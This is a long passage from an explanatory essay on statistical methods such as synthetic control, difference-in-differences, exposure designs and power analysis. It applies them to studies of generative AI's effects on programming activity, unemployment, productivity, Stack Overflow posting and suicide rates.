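The blend should match the treated country closely over a long period before the change, because a close match over a short period may be luck. Suppose that the true level of fraud is the same everywhere and each country's figure wobbles at random by about 5 a year. With dozens of donors and only a few earlier years, some blend will reproduce the treated country's wobbles almost exactly, which statisticians call overfitting. It cannot reproduce the new wobbles after the change. If the blend is half one donor and half another, the typical gap afterwards is 5 × √(1 + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 6.1, against nearly zero before, which looks like a large effect even though there is none. Abadie and colleagues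 proved in 2010 that the possible bias shrinks as the number of earlier periods grows, and increases with the number of donors.

Placebo rankings give some protection against overfitting, because the blends built for the donor countries overfit too. Another check is to pretend that the change happened earlier. Abadie and colleagues did this with German reunification, moving it to 1975. They built the blend only from data before that date, and it still tracked West Germany until 1990.

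*Springboards to overconfidence* (2023), a blog post prompted by a flawed synthetic control study of crime in Philadelphia, points out that papers on methods tend to present cases where the method worked. California and West Germany are such cases, and both had decades of steady data on a single large change, which no study of generative AI can have yet.

### Adding weights for time

Dmitry Arkhangelsky, Susan Athey and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* (2021). Their estimate is

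(Y_T,after − Σ_t λ_t Y_Tt) − Σ_k w_k (Y_k,after − Σ_t λ_t Y_kt),

where "after" means the average over the later periods, t runs over the earlier periods, and λ_t is the weight of each of them. If every donor and every earlier period counts equally, this is ordinary difference-in-differences. Setting every λ_t to zero, so that nothing is subtracted for the past, turns it into synthetic control. The new method estimates both sets of weights from the data.

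The donor weights now only have to make the blend run parallel to the treated country, however far apart the two are. Suppose the donors are the same three as before, and the treated country had 180, 185 and 200 frauds per 100,000 in the three years before a ban and 195 after it. All the donors are lower, so synthetic control puts all its weight on C, the highest, and estimates that the ban added 45 frauds per 100,000. But a blend of half A and half B runs 100 below the treated country in all three years before the ban. If that gap had held, the treated country would have reached 210 without the ban, so the estimated effect is −15. The method also includes a penalty that spreads weight over more donors, which reduces overfitting.

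The time weights favour the earlier periods that best predict the donors' later figures. Suppose the treated country is 20, 20 and 30 above its blend in the three periods before a change and 50 above it afterwards. Weighting the three periods equally gives an estimated effect of 26.7. If the last of them predicts the donors' later figures far better than the first two, perhaps because those fell during pandemic lockdowns, it may get all the weight, and the estimate is 20. That is more accurate if the gap had moved to a new level before the change, but still too high if the gap was on a rising trend.

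### ChatGPT and programming in 147 countries

OpenAI left some countries out when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity* (Quispe and Grijalba, 2024) compares 120 countries that had access with 27 that did not. It uses GitHub's public counts of pushes (uploads of code), repositories (software projects) and developer accounts for each country and quarter from the start of 2020. Quispe and Grijalba describe 11 quarters before the launch and 2 from the launch on, ending in March 2023. However, their main table has 2,352 observations, which is 147 countries times 16 quarters, so the estimates appear to run to the end of 2023.

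They applied all three methods. Figures are per 100,000 people, with standard errors in brackets.

| Outcome | Baseline average | Difference-in-differences | Synthetic control | Synthetic difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 742 | +899 (147) | +595 (437) | +646 (146) |
| Repositories | 1,098 | +1,657 (342) | +465 (621) | +205 (134) |
| Developers | 527 | +579 (109) | +14 (204) | +52 (46) |

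For pushes, all three estimates are large and positive, although the synthetic control estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a fall of about 260 to a rise of about 1,450. For repositories and developers, only the difference-in-differences estimates are significant, and the one for developers is eleven times the synthetic difference-in-differences estimate. Quispe told GitHub (2024) that parallel trends did not hold between the two groups, which is a good reason to discard the difference-in-differences column. Repositories and accounts also accumulate, since GitHub keeps counting inactive ones, so countries that were adding more of them each year would have kept pulling ahead without ChatGPT. The abstract nonetheless reports a significant positive impact on all three outcomes.

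That leaves the estimate for pushes, an increase of 646 on a baseline of 742, or 87%, which is hard to believe. If a third of developers had taken up ChatGPT, each of them would have had to push code 3.6 times as often as before. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written code and followed individual developers over time. They estimate that by the end of 2024 AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised the number of changes developers saved by 3.6%. They think measurement error makes their figure too low, but the experiments they review imply an increase of only 6% to 16% at the same level of use. A push can bundle several saved changes, so the units differ, but that hardly explains such a large gap.

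The results for individual programming languages are stranger. Synthetic difference-in-differences gives 1.7 extra developers per 100,000 using Rust, a language for systems software, on a baseline of 0.4. If that were ChatGPT's effect, it would have multiplied the number of Rust programmers by about five. More likely, Rust was spreading anyway, mostly in rich countries with many programmers, and few of those countries were in the control group.

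Using counts per head instead of percentages makes this worse, because the same percentage growth adds far more pushes in a country that starts high. Synthetic difference-in-differences can handle a constant gap between countries, but a weighted average of slow-growing donors can never grow faster than the fastest of them. Two easy checks would be to use logarithms, which turn equal percentage growth into equal changes, and to pretend that ChatGPT came out a year earlier. With 27 donors and only eleven quarters before the launch, there is also plenty of room for overfitting, even with the penalty, though Quispe regards the method as a remedy for having so few quarters and the published trends look nearly parallel before the launch.

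### The countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI at first withheld ChatGPT from China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Venezuela, among others. Many of these places were under American sanctions, censored the internet or both, and sanctions and censorship affect programming directly, whether or not people have a chatbot. Quispe and Grijalba dropped Hong Kong because it had unusually many pushes. Hong Kong had no official access to ChatGPT, and as a rich city it would have been one of the few donors resembling the richer treated countries.

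Russia is the clearest case of a donor country that had its own shock. Many Russians, including many programmers, left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and again after the mobilisation that September. They went to places such as Armenia, Georgia and Serbia, where ChatGPT was available. Their GitHub pushes moved from a control country to treated countries just before ChatGPT launched, and the Russians who stayed lost some of their colleagues. GitHub data are also a poor record of programming in China, where, as Daniotti and colleagues note, many developers use a domestic rival called Gitee.

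When Quispe presented the study in Munich, researchers raised a different objection, that people in the control countries could reach ChatGPT through VPNs. Quispe reasonably replied that the restrictions were still a serious obstacle to widespread use. In any case, VPN access, like evasion of Italy's ban, would normally make the estimate too small, so correcting for it would raise the 87% and make it even less plausible.

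VPNs can also push the estimate up, because they distort GitHub's country counts as well as web traffic. A programmer in Moscow who connects through the Netherlands to use ChatGPT, and leaves the VPN on while working, counts as Dutch. This miscounting begins when ChatGPT appears. Because every country has equal weight in the average, one small treated country with many VPN servers could shift the result noticeably.

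In a summary for the World Bank, Quispe and Grijalba advise policymakers that deregulating access to tools like ChatGPT could promote economic growth. Their paper also says that some governments banned ChatGPT. But the treated group consists of the countries where OpenAI chose to offer it. If a country lacks ChatGPT because OpenAI will not offer it there, its government has no restriction to remove.

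## What if almost every country gets the technology at once?

Quispe and Grijalba had 27 countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. Nearly all the others got it on the same day, and companies now usually release a major model within days in almost every country they serve. A researcher who wants to know what a new model did to fraud in France can't use Spain as a control, because Spain got it at about the same time. Methods for staggered adoption don't help either. *Treatment Effects in Staggered Adoption Designs with Non-Parallel Trends* (2023) points out that once every place has the treatment, no method that relies on a comparison group can recover its effects in later periods.

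The few countries left without official access are unusual, and people in some of them use the technology anyway. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, trained a classifier to recognise scientific abstracts that ChatGPT had polished, and ran it on preprints, which are papers that researchers post before a journal accepts them. By August 2023 it flagged about 12.6% of preprints, and the share was higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT, mainly China, than in countries where it did. Classifier errors can't easily explain the gap, because before ChatGPT existed the classifier flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints, with no consistent difference between the two groups.

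The Berlin think tank GPPi (2026) estimates from leaked documents that only a few percent of people in China use VPNs, although the data come from the country's most heavily surveilled region. However, scientists who publish in a second language have an unusually strong reason to get around a block. China may therefore be a reasonable control country for studying the general public but useless for studying academic writing.

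### Comparing more exposed with less exposed countries

Without untreated countries, researchers usually compare countries that use AI a lot with countries that use it less, before and after a release:

Y_jt = country effect_j + period effect_t + b × (exposure_j × after_t) + error.

This is the two-way fixed effects regression again, with exposure in place of a law. The period effect absorbs any change that all countries share. The variable after_t is 0 before the release and 1 afterwards, and the coefficient b is the extra change in the outcome for each extra unit of exposure.

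Suppose the outcome is the number of frauds per 100,000 people, and exposure is the number of adults in ten who use a chatbot. AI adds 5 + 2 × exposure to the fraud rate, which would have risen by 2 in every country without AI.

| Country | Exposure | Fraud before | After, without AI | Added by AI | Fraud after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 100 | 102 | 7 | 109 | +9 |
| Middle | 2 | 60 | 62 | 9 | 71 | +11 |
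| High | 3 | 140 | 142 | 11 | 153 | +13 |

The researcher sees only each country's exposure and its fraud rates before and after. The changes lie on the line 7 + 2 × exposure, so the regression correctly finds b = 2. The period effect is 7, which combines the 2 that would have happened anyway with the 5 that AI added everywhere. Those 5 might come from scammers abroad who now write better messages to people in every country, however many locals use chatbots. Multiplying b by the average exposure gives an estimate of 4 frauds per 100,000 people added by AI, when it actually added 9.

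The same figures would appear if fraud was going to rise by 7 anyway and AI added only 2 × exposure. They would also appear if fraud was going to rise by 17 and AI prevented 8, 6 and 4 frauds in the three countries. Adding more countries would not show which explanation is right, because all three predict the same data.

Economists call this the missing intercept, because the regression identifies the slope of the line but not its starting height. The economist Benjamin Moll explains it in lecture slides with the equation

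y_it = α + βx_it + γX_t + ε_it,

where x_it is a region's own exposure and X_t is the average over all regions. Raising exposure by one unit everywhere changes the average outcome by β + γ. But X_t is the same for every region in a given year, so the period effects absorb γX_t and the regression returns only β. In the fraud example β is 2 and γ is 2.5, because the average exposure of 2 adds 5 frauds everywhere.

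γ can also be negative. Suppose illustrators who use AI take commissions away from illustrators in countries with less AI, and the world's total stays the same. Countries with more AI gain commissions, so β is positive, but β + γ is zero. Moll's best-known example of the problem is a 2013 study by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, which attributed a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing jobs to import competition. To get this figure, they scaled up a difference between regions to the whole country, which requires strong assumptions.

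The missing intercept can be small. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf, 2023) gives conditions under which an economy responds to extra private spending just as it does to extra government spending, so that evidence on government spending over time can be used to estimate the intercept. For the 2008 US tax rebates, the estimate is close to zero. *Estimating the Missing Intercept* (Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman, 2025) proposes a way to estimate the shared and local effects together, and also applies it to government spending. However, unlike changes in government spending, which have happened many times, the public release of generative AI has happened roughly once.

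Another approach is to compare the outcome with something in the same places that AI should not affect. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, studied 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer websites, all of which ChatGPT reached at the same time. A list of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", rose about 14% above its earlier trend. Liu also drew up 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been equally common, and the largest rise among them was about 7%. The ordinary words serve as the control, so the comparison can detect a rise that all the sites share. Fraud might similarly be compared with burglary in the same countries. This would work only if the two would have followed parallel trends without AI, which is doubtful because crime was already moving online.

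### When exposure is a matter of degree

Even estimating the slope requires a stronger assumption than ordinary difference-in-differences does. Parallel trends is about what would have happened without AI. Comparing a high-exposure country with a low-exposure one also requires assuming that the low-exposure country shows how the high-exposure country would have changed at low exposure. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) calls this strong parallel trends. It fails when countries respond differently to the same amount of AI.

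Suppose 10% of workers in a poor country and 30% in a rich one use AI, and the two economies would otherwise have grown equally fast. AI raises output per hour by 1% in the poor country and 6% in the rich one. If use in the rich country had stopped at 10%, the gain there would still have been 4%, perhaps because its firms are better organised. So 2 points of the 5-point gap come from higher use, and the other 3 from the rich country's greater gain at the same level of use. A regression across the two countries would give 0.25 points of output for each point of use, but the true figure in the rich country is 0.1. This bias is likely whenever countries adopt AI faster because they have more to gain from it.

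The bias can also be downward. If the first users benefit most, AI might add 5% to output in a country where 10% use it and 4% in a country where 40% do. The regression would then give a negative slope, although AI raised output in both. *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences* (2015) similarly concludes that if no control group has stable exposure, a study's results depend on assuming that effects are equal across groups.

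A few untreated countries make the coefficient harder to interpret. If the fraud example had a fourth country that AI did not reach, where fraud rose by 2, the regression would give b = 3.5. Yu (2026), in *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment*, shows that such a coefficient is a weighted average of the slope among treated places, here 2, and their average effect divided by their average exposure, here 9 / 2 = 4.5. The weights depend on how many places are untreated, so two studies of the same technology could report different coefficients just because one included more untreated countries. Yu reports the two quantities separately, which seems the right remedy.

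Fitting a straight line can also hide the levels of exposure at which the response occurs. Callaway and colleagues re-analysed a 1983 reform that made labour more expensive for American hospitals with many patients on Medicare, the public insurance for older people. They found that the shift towards equipment was 50% larger than the usual regression estimate. The response was steep among hospitals with little exposure and slightly negative over most of the range of exposure.

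### Unemployment in 133 countries

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Labor Market Shock*, Paul, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) applied an exposure design to unemployment between 2010 and 2024. They took published scores of how far AI can do the work in each occupation and averaged them for each country, weighted by its mix of jobs in 2010. A country with many clerks and analysts therefore scores higher than one with many farmers. They then estimated how unemployment changed in more exposed countries from 2018, as earlier kinds of AI spread, and the further change from 2022.

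Each additional unit of exposure is associated with unemployment 1.82 percentage points lower from 2018. From 2022 the estimate is a rise of 0.87 points, which is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.90 to 2.64). Countries' scores typically differ by about 0.3 units, and for a difference of that size the interval runs from a fall of 0.3 points to a rise of 0.8. The study therefore does not rule out a rise large enough to worry any government, and Paul and colleagues say that three years of data are too few.

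Much of the fall in unemployment from 2018 is probably due to older trends. Between 2014–16 and 2017–19, unemployment fell by 2.17 points for each unit of exposure, more than the fall in the main analysis. This comparison is an imperfect placebo test for the earlier kinds of AI, because it counts 2018 and 2019 as "before" while the main analysis counts them as treated. But the design does fail the test for generative AI, which arrived after all of these years.

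The estimates from 2022 also rely on an instrument, a variable that should affect unemployment only by shifting exposure to AI. Paul and colleagues use an index of how ready governments are for AI. But unemployment was already falling in countries with high readiness before 2020, so readiness seems to be related to unemployment through something other than chatbots. Replacing the index with a similar one from the International Monetary Fund gives similar results, but this is weak reassurance because the second index covers much the same national qualities and could share the same bias.

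It is also unclear how well the exposure index measures actual use. Paul and colleagues calculated the index from two independent sets of occupation scores, and the two versions have a correlation of 0.99. They correctly infer from this that a country's job mix determines its score, but neither version includes data on use.

Surveys offer a partial test. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries whether they use generative AI at work. In early 2026, 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers did, ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in the UK. Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and demographics accounted for 55% of the gaps with the United States, so an index built from occupations alone would leave at least 45% of those gaps unexplained. Most of the rest seems to depend on employers, since these factors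 and employer encouragement to use AI together accounted for nearly all of the difference between the United States and Europe.

The mix of jobs varies far more among 133 countries than among seven rich ones, so the index may track AI use better worldwide. It would then also track national wealth, which affects unemployment in many other ways.

Even with a perfect index, the regression could not measure an effect that was the same in every country. If chatbots raised unemployment by half a percentage point everywhere, the year effects would absorb the rise and the regression would show no effect. Paul and colleagues' design therefore could not have detected job losses spread evenly across countries, yet they conclude that there is little empirical support for policies that anticipate job losses from AI. They do recommend retraining and better data.

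### Productivity in Europe and the United States

Bick and colleagues also study productivity, comparing industries as well as countries. Across 29 European countries, industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 percentage points higher had 2 to 5 points of extra productivity growth over periods ending in 2024. A placebo test using the same analysis for 2015 to 2019 shows almost no effect. In the United States, industries where the share of workers using AI was 10 points higher had 3.7 points of extra growth between 2019 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends, or 2.9 points if the period starts in 2022.

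They stress that these estimates are not causal. Periods that start in 2019 include three years before ChatGPT and a pandemic that affected industries very differently. Bick and colleagues also find that workers use AI more at firms with better personnel management, and such firms may become more productive even without AI.

The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. American workers report time savings from AI that add up to 2.3% of all working time. Since 43% of workers use AI, that is about 0.5% for every 10 points of use. The slope between American industries is five to seven times as large. Some of that excess could be real, since better products and reorganised work don't show up as time saved. But at 3.7% for every 10 points of use, the 43% of workers who use AI would imply 16 points of extra growth since 2019. That is more than the 13% by which American output per hour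 would usually grow in six years, based on its average of about 2% a year since 1995.

Bick and colleagues don't make this calculation. The slope compares industries with one another, and the country effects in the European analysis absorb any gain from AI that is shared by all of a country's industries. To compare whole countries, they use reported time savings, which imply that AI has raised productivity by 0.5 to 1.3 points more in the United States than in the European countries they surveyed.

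### When the controls are treated too

A fabricated video made in one country can reach viewers in every other. Economists call it a spillover when a treatment affects places that the study counts as untreated. Suppose fabricated videos lower trust in the news by 6 points in a country that allows AI video tools, and by 4 points in a neighbouring country that bans the tools but where people see many of the same videos. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second fall from the first and gives an effect of 2 points. Spillovers usually pull estimates towards zero in this way, because the comparison country experiences a weaker version of the same effect.

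Estimates are too large when the treatment moves harm from one place to another. If one country's ban drives scammers into a neighbouring country of the same size, fraud might fall by 10 per 100,000 people in the first country and rise by 10 in the second. Comparing the two countries gives an estimated effect of −20 per 100,000, although the total number of frauds hasn't changed.

### Stack Overflow and its four controls

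One response is to compare against groups that the technology reaches less. ChatGPT can privately answer many of the questions that programmers post on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website. To measure how far ChatGPT replaced the site, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023), in *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, compared Stack Overflow's weekly posts with those on four other sites. Two were the Russian-language version of Stack Overflow and a similar Chinese site, Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, because the free version of ChatGPT was poor at mathematics. The team published a revised version of the paper, *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, in 2024.

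| | 2023 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Period in the main analysis | January 2019 to June 2023 | January 2022 to May 2023 |
| Separate trend for each site | In the main analysis | Only as a check |
| Average fall after the release | 16% | 15% |
| Fall by the end of April 2023 | About 25% | About 25% |
| Figure in the abstract | 16% | 25% |

The headline figure rose from 16% to 25% because the abstract switched from reporting the average effect to reporting the later one. The estimates themselves hardly changed despite a shorter period and a different treatment of trends, which counts in the study's favour. But the uncertainty is considerable, as the published standard error is consistent with an average fall of anywhere from 5% to 24%. For questions alone, the fall is 10% and not significant at the 5% level, although asking questions is what a chatbot most obviously replaces. With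 one treated site and four controls, a placebo ranking could not give a p-value below 0.2.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues call their 25% estimate a lower bound, because ChatGPT probably reduced posting on the control sites as well. If ChatGPT reduced posting by a fraction t on Stack Overflow and s on the control sites, the study's estimate is 1 − (1 − t) / (1 − s). If s is 10%, an estimate of 25% implies a true fall of 32.5%. Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000, so posting on the control sites must have fallen by roughly a tenth. If ChatGPT caused all of that fall on the control sites, it reduced posting on Stack Overflow by about a third.

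Some evidence suggests that the controls were exposed. Hong Kong Free Press reported in March 2023 that schoolchildren in China were using ChatGPT through VPNs, for programming among other things. Programmers probably find VPNs easier to use than most people do, so Segmentfault's users may resemble the scientists in Bao and colleagues' study more than they resemble the general public. The mathematics forums may not have been insulated either. Among the sites that Liu studied, AI vocabulary grew no more and no less on those with a lot of mathematical notation than on others, after allowing for size, answer length and how often people edit answers. But Liu measures how people write their answers, not how often they post, which is what the Stack Overflow study measures.

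The lower bound also holds only if the control sites had no shocks of their own. The main analysis in the published version uses 2022 as its baseline, and many Russian programmers emigrated that year. If posting on the Russian site was unusually low in 2022 and recovered in 2023, the study overstates ChatGPT's effect. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that their results hold without the Russian and Chinese sites, but the only controls left are then two forums for mathematicians.

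Differences within Stack Overflow support the causal reading. Posts fell more for programming languages with more public code for ChatGPT to learn from (a correlation of −0.45 across 69 languages). Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, followed the site until 2025 and found that, among questions about Python, a popular language, the share that were basic fell from a third to 7%, while the share that were advanced rose from 15% to 54%. Shares don't show how the total changed, so the intercept is missing here too. If the total fell by more than 72%, people asked fewer advanced questions as well.

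By May 2024, weekly posts on Stack Overflow had fallen to about 30,000. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reported this figure but did not extend their comparison with four other sites to that date. By then, people in Russia and China could use models at least as good as the original ChatGPT, and newer models had become much better at mathematics, so none of the four sites was still a valid control.

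## How large must an effect be to show up in national figures?

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by a third within months of ChatGPT's release, a drop large enough to see on a chart. Most other changes that people attribute to generative AI would be harder to see, because they affect only part of a population and national figures also include everyone else.

Suppose a share p of the population uses a chatbot, and use multiplies a person's risk of some harm by R. If everyone would otherwise have a risk of r, the national rate is (1 − p) × r + p × R × r. This equals r × [1 + p × (R − 1)], so the national rate changes by

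p × (R − 1).

If 20% of people use the chatbot and it raises their risk by 10% (R = 1.1), the national rate rises by 2%, for example from 100 to 102 victims per 100,000 people. In a country of 60 million, that is 1,200 extra victims a year. But if the rate usually changes by about 5% from one year to the next, a 2% rise is within the normal variation.

The formula assumes that, without the chatbot, users would have had the same risk as everyone else. If their risk would have been k times as high, p has to be their share of the cases that would have happened anyway, which is pk / (pk + 1 − p). Suppose a chatbot affects 1% of people, but those people already have 50 times the usual risk. They account for 34% of cases, so a 10% rise in their risk raises the national rate by 3.4% rather than 0.1%.

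The formula also leaves out people who are affected without using the technology. In the invented country that banned chatbots, scammers' better tools raised the risk of fraud by 10% for chatbot users and by 40% for everyone else. With 30% of adults using chatbots, the national rate rose by 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 40% = 31%. Averaging in non-users doesn't hide a harm that reaches everybody, so national figures are better suited to detecting fraud than the effects of tutoring or companionship.

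People can also use the formula backwards, to work out the effect on individuals from a claimed national change: R = 1 + change / p. For chatbots to have caused a 10% national rise in self-harm when 20% of people use them, they must have raised users' risk by 50%. If 5% use them, users' risk must have tripled. Falls are limited because nobody's risk can drop below zero. If a tool's users would have suffered 5% of cases, it can't directly prevent more than 5% of cases. The same problem arises for the supposed link between medical cannabis laws and fewer opioid deaths.

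### Statistical power with few countries

Statistical power is the probability that a study finds a statistically significant effect in the right direction when the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose countries' yearly changes in some outcome differ from one another with a standard deviation of s, and a study compares n treated countries with m control countries. The standard error of the estimate is s × √(1/n + 1/m). To reach 80% power, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to get past the 5% significance threshold, and another 0.84 so that four estimates in five do so. With s = 5%, this gives:

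| Treated countries | Control countries | Standard error, points | Smallest effect with 80% power | Rise in users' risk if 20% are users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5.1 | 14.3% | 72% |
| 5 | 20 | 2.5 | 7.0% | 35% |
| 20 | 20 | 1.6 | 4.4% | 22% |
| 98 | 98 | 0.7 | 2.0% | 10% |

Detecting the 2% effect would take 196 countries, which is nearly all of them. Neighbouring countries that resemble one another also provide less information than the formula assumes. Extra years of data help, but less than they seem to, because a shock in one year often persists into the next.

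Adding treated places helps only while enough untreated places remain. *Choosing an analytic approach*, a guide to evaluating state policies, gives the example of American rules that let people obtain naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, without a personal prescription. Of the 50 states and Washington DC, 18 had such a rule in 2015 and 33 did not. By 2017, 44 had one and 7 did not. With s = 5%, the standard error of a simple comparison between the two groups would have risen from 1.5 to 2.0 points.

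Researchers also need large effects when they randomize whole communities. *Performance of model-based vs. permutation tests* describes a trial that randomly assigned communities to a programme against opioid deaths. Its designers assumed that the programme would cut those deaths by 40%.

### Why weak studies exaggerate

Low power also makes significant results misleading. Suppose a ban in one country raises some harm by 2%, and the standard error is 5 percentage points. An estimate is significant only if it is at least 9.8% in either direction, so no significant estimate can be close to the truth. About 6% of such studies would find a significant rise and about 1% a significant fall. Roughly one significant result in eight would therefore have the wrong sign, and the significant estimates would average 12% in size, six times the real effect.

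Journals and newspapers prefer significant results, so readers mostly see exaggerated estimates. The 50% fall reported in the first study of Italy's ChatGPT ban may be an example, since the larger version of the study found no clear effect overall.

### Invented laws and real deaths

Two simulation studies measured how often these errors occur. Schell, Griffin and Morral (2018), in *Evaluating Methods to Estimate the Effect of State Laws on Firearm Deaths*, took the real yearly figures for US states from 1979 to 2014. They picked 3, 15 or 35 states at random and pretended that each had passed a gun law on a random date. In some runs the law had no effect. In others they altered the figures as if the law had raised or lowered firearm deaths by about 3%, equivalent to 1,000 deaths a year if every state had it. They created 5,000 datasets for each combination of conditions and tried more than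 100 ways of estimating the effect.

When the law had no effect, the standard difference-in-differences regression, weighted by population, still found a significant effect 62% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Clustering by state reduced this to 20%. The best method predicted each state's death rate from the previous year's rate and tested for a shift when the law took effect. The table compares this method with the standard regression when the law works immediately. For the last three columns, Schell and colleagues first corrected both methods so that each had a false alarm rate of exactly 5%.

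| Method | False alarms before correction | Power, 3 states | Power, 15 states | Power, 35 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard regression, clustered by state | 20% | 6% | 9% | 13% |
| Best method | 3% | 8% | 27% | 50% |

Even the best method missed the effect half the time when 35 states had the law. When only three states had it and the effect took five years to build up, 18% of the best method's significant results had the wrong sign, compared with up to 37% for other methods. Essentially all significant estimates were larger than the true effect.

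Firearm deaths are among the best-measured outcomes in social science, because almost every one enters a national database under a common classification. Schell and colleagues assigned their simulated laws at random, but real laws tend to correlate with other features of a state, which lowers statistical power further. Collecting more data can't solve the problem, because the figures already include every state and nearly every death.

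Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021), in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model*, repeated the exercise with opioid deaths from 1999 to 2016, which varied more between states. The standard regression gave false alarms up to 67% of the time. For a law that changed deaths by 5%, the linear methods had a power of only 4% to 11%. For a law that changed deaths by 25% in 30 states, the method based on the previous year's rate had a power of 73%, compared with 27% for the standard regression. When every state counted equally, the figures were 81% and 40%.

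The best-performing method depends on knowing when the effect began. That date is harder to identify for AI than for a new law, because people take up chatbots gradually. Schell and colleagues warn that moving it by a single year can produce an entirely different estimate.

Low power helps to explain why experts on gun laws disagree. *Justify your model*, by Schell, Morral and colleagues, lists seven estimates of how laws that make it easier to carry a gun affect murder. The estimates range from a 5% fall to a 7% rise, although all are based on similar or identical data. The paper recommends Bayesian methods, which start from a range of effects that the researchers consider plausible and update it with the data. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach. Bayesian methods avoid sorting results into significant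 and insignificant, but with only a few treated states the answer would largely repeat the researchers' starting assumptions.

### Suicide and chatbots

Families have sued OpenAI over suicides that they blame on ChatGPT. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 accounts from people who reported harm to their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Four described a death by suicide. The researchers say that such self-selected, unverified reports do not show how common the harm is or whether chatbots caused it.

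OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026). Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) argues that chatbots could harm some of these people and help others. National figures would show only the net result. For example, the national suicide rate would not change if chatbots raised the risk by 30% for people who would have accounted for 10% of suicides and lowered it by 10% for people who would have accounted for 30%.

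The effect could also run in one direction but be too small to see. Public Health Post's *AI-Generated Depression* describes a survey of more than 20,000 Americans, 10% of whom used AI every day. If daily use raised a person's risk of suicide by 10%, the national number would rise by 1%. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* gives 48,824 suicides in the United States in 2024, so that rise would be about 490 deaths a year. But the suicide rate rose by 37% between 2000 and 2018, or about 1.8% a year, long before chatbots were common. At that pace, a 1% rise takes about seven months.

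The same survey found more depressive symptoms, including thoughts of death or suicide, among daily users. This comparison is between individuals, so dilution is not a problem, but the difference may arise because depressed people turn to AI more often.

A study of the 988 crisis line shows what a population-level test can detect. The United States launched the hotline in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers used deaths from 1999 to June 2022 to forecast how many people aged 15 to 34 would die by suicide from then until the end of 2024. *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths* (Becker's Behavioral Health) reports 35,529 deaths against a forecast of 39,901.

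Chatbots are unlikely to explain this 11% fall, although they spread in the same months. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* cites a survey in which 22.2% of people aged 18 to 21 asked generative AI for mental health advice. If that share held for everyone aged 15 to 34 throughout the period, then by the same formula chatbots would have had to halve users' risk to cause the fall. Almost nobody used them at the start, so the effect would have had to be even larger.

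Similarly, the hotline could directly prevent 11% of the deaths only if it reached at least 11% of the people who would otherwise have died. This is possible because its callers are at unusually high risk. GV Health News' *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* reports that suicides were 18.2% below the forecast in the ten states where hotline use grew most, and 10.6% below it in the ten with the lowest use. The difference supports the researchers' view that the hotline saved lives, but the 10.6% gap in the low-use states suggests that something else also lowered deaths or that the forecast was too high. Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* also notes that the hotline may not explain the whole drop.

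Forecasts of this kind are sensitive to the earlier trend. Aubel, Lund and colleagues (2026) note in *Public Awareness and Perceptions of the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, or about 3.5% a year. If a forecast assumed that this growth would continue but deaths levelled off for reasons unrelated to chatbots, deaths over the next two and a half years would be about 4% below the forecast. If the forecast could be wrong by 5% in either direction, chatbots could have caused or prevented 2,000 deaths in that period without anyone being able to tell.

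The choice of baseline matters as much. Axios' *Young adult suicide rates are rising almost nationwide* (2025) reports that the rate among Americans aged 18 to 27 rose by nearly 20% between 2014 and 2024. The 11% fall is relative to a forecast, so both figures can be true, and critics and defenders of chatbots could each quote the one that supports their view.

Counts of users who died can also mislead. Marketing Magazine's *How Many Suicides Because Of ChatGPT?* traces a claim of 1,500 deaths a week to a rough calculation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman took 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that 10% of the people who died had talked to ChatGPT. The result estimates how many had used ChatGPT, and would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on suicide. If ChatGPT raised users' risk by 10%, about 136 of the 1,500 deaths would be due to it. If it lowered their risk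 by 10%, it would have prevented about 167 other deaths.

Data on individuals are more promising than national totals because they can show both chatbot use and an outcome in the same person. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched patients' health records for psychotic episodes in which chatbots played a role. Researchers using such records still have to estimate what would have happened to each person without the chatbot.

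### Elections

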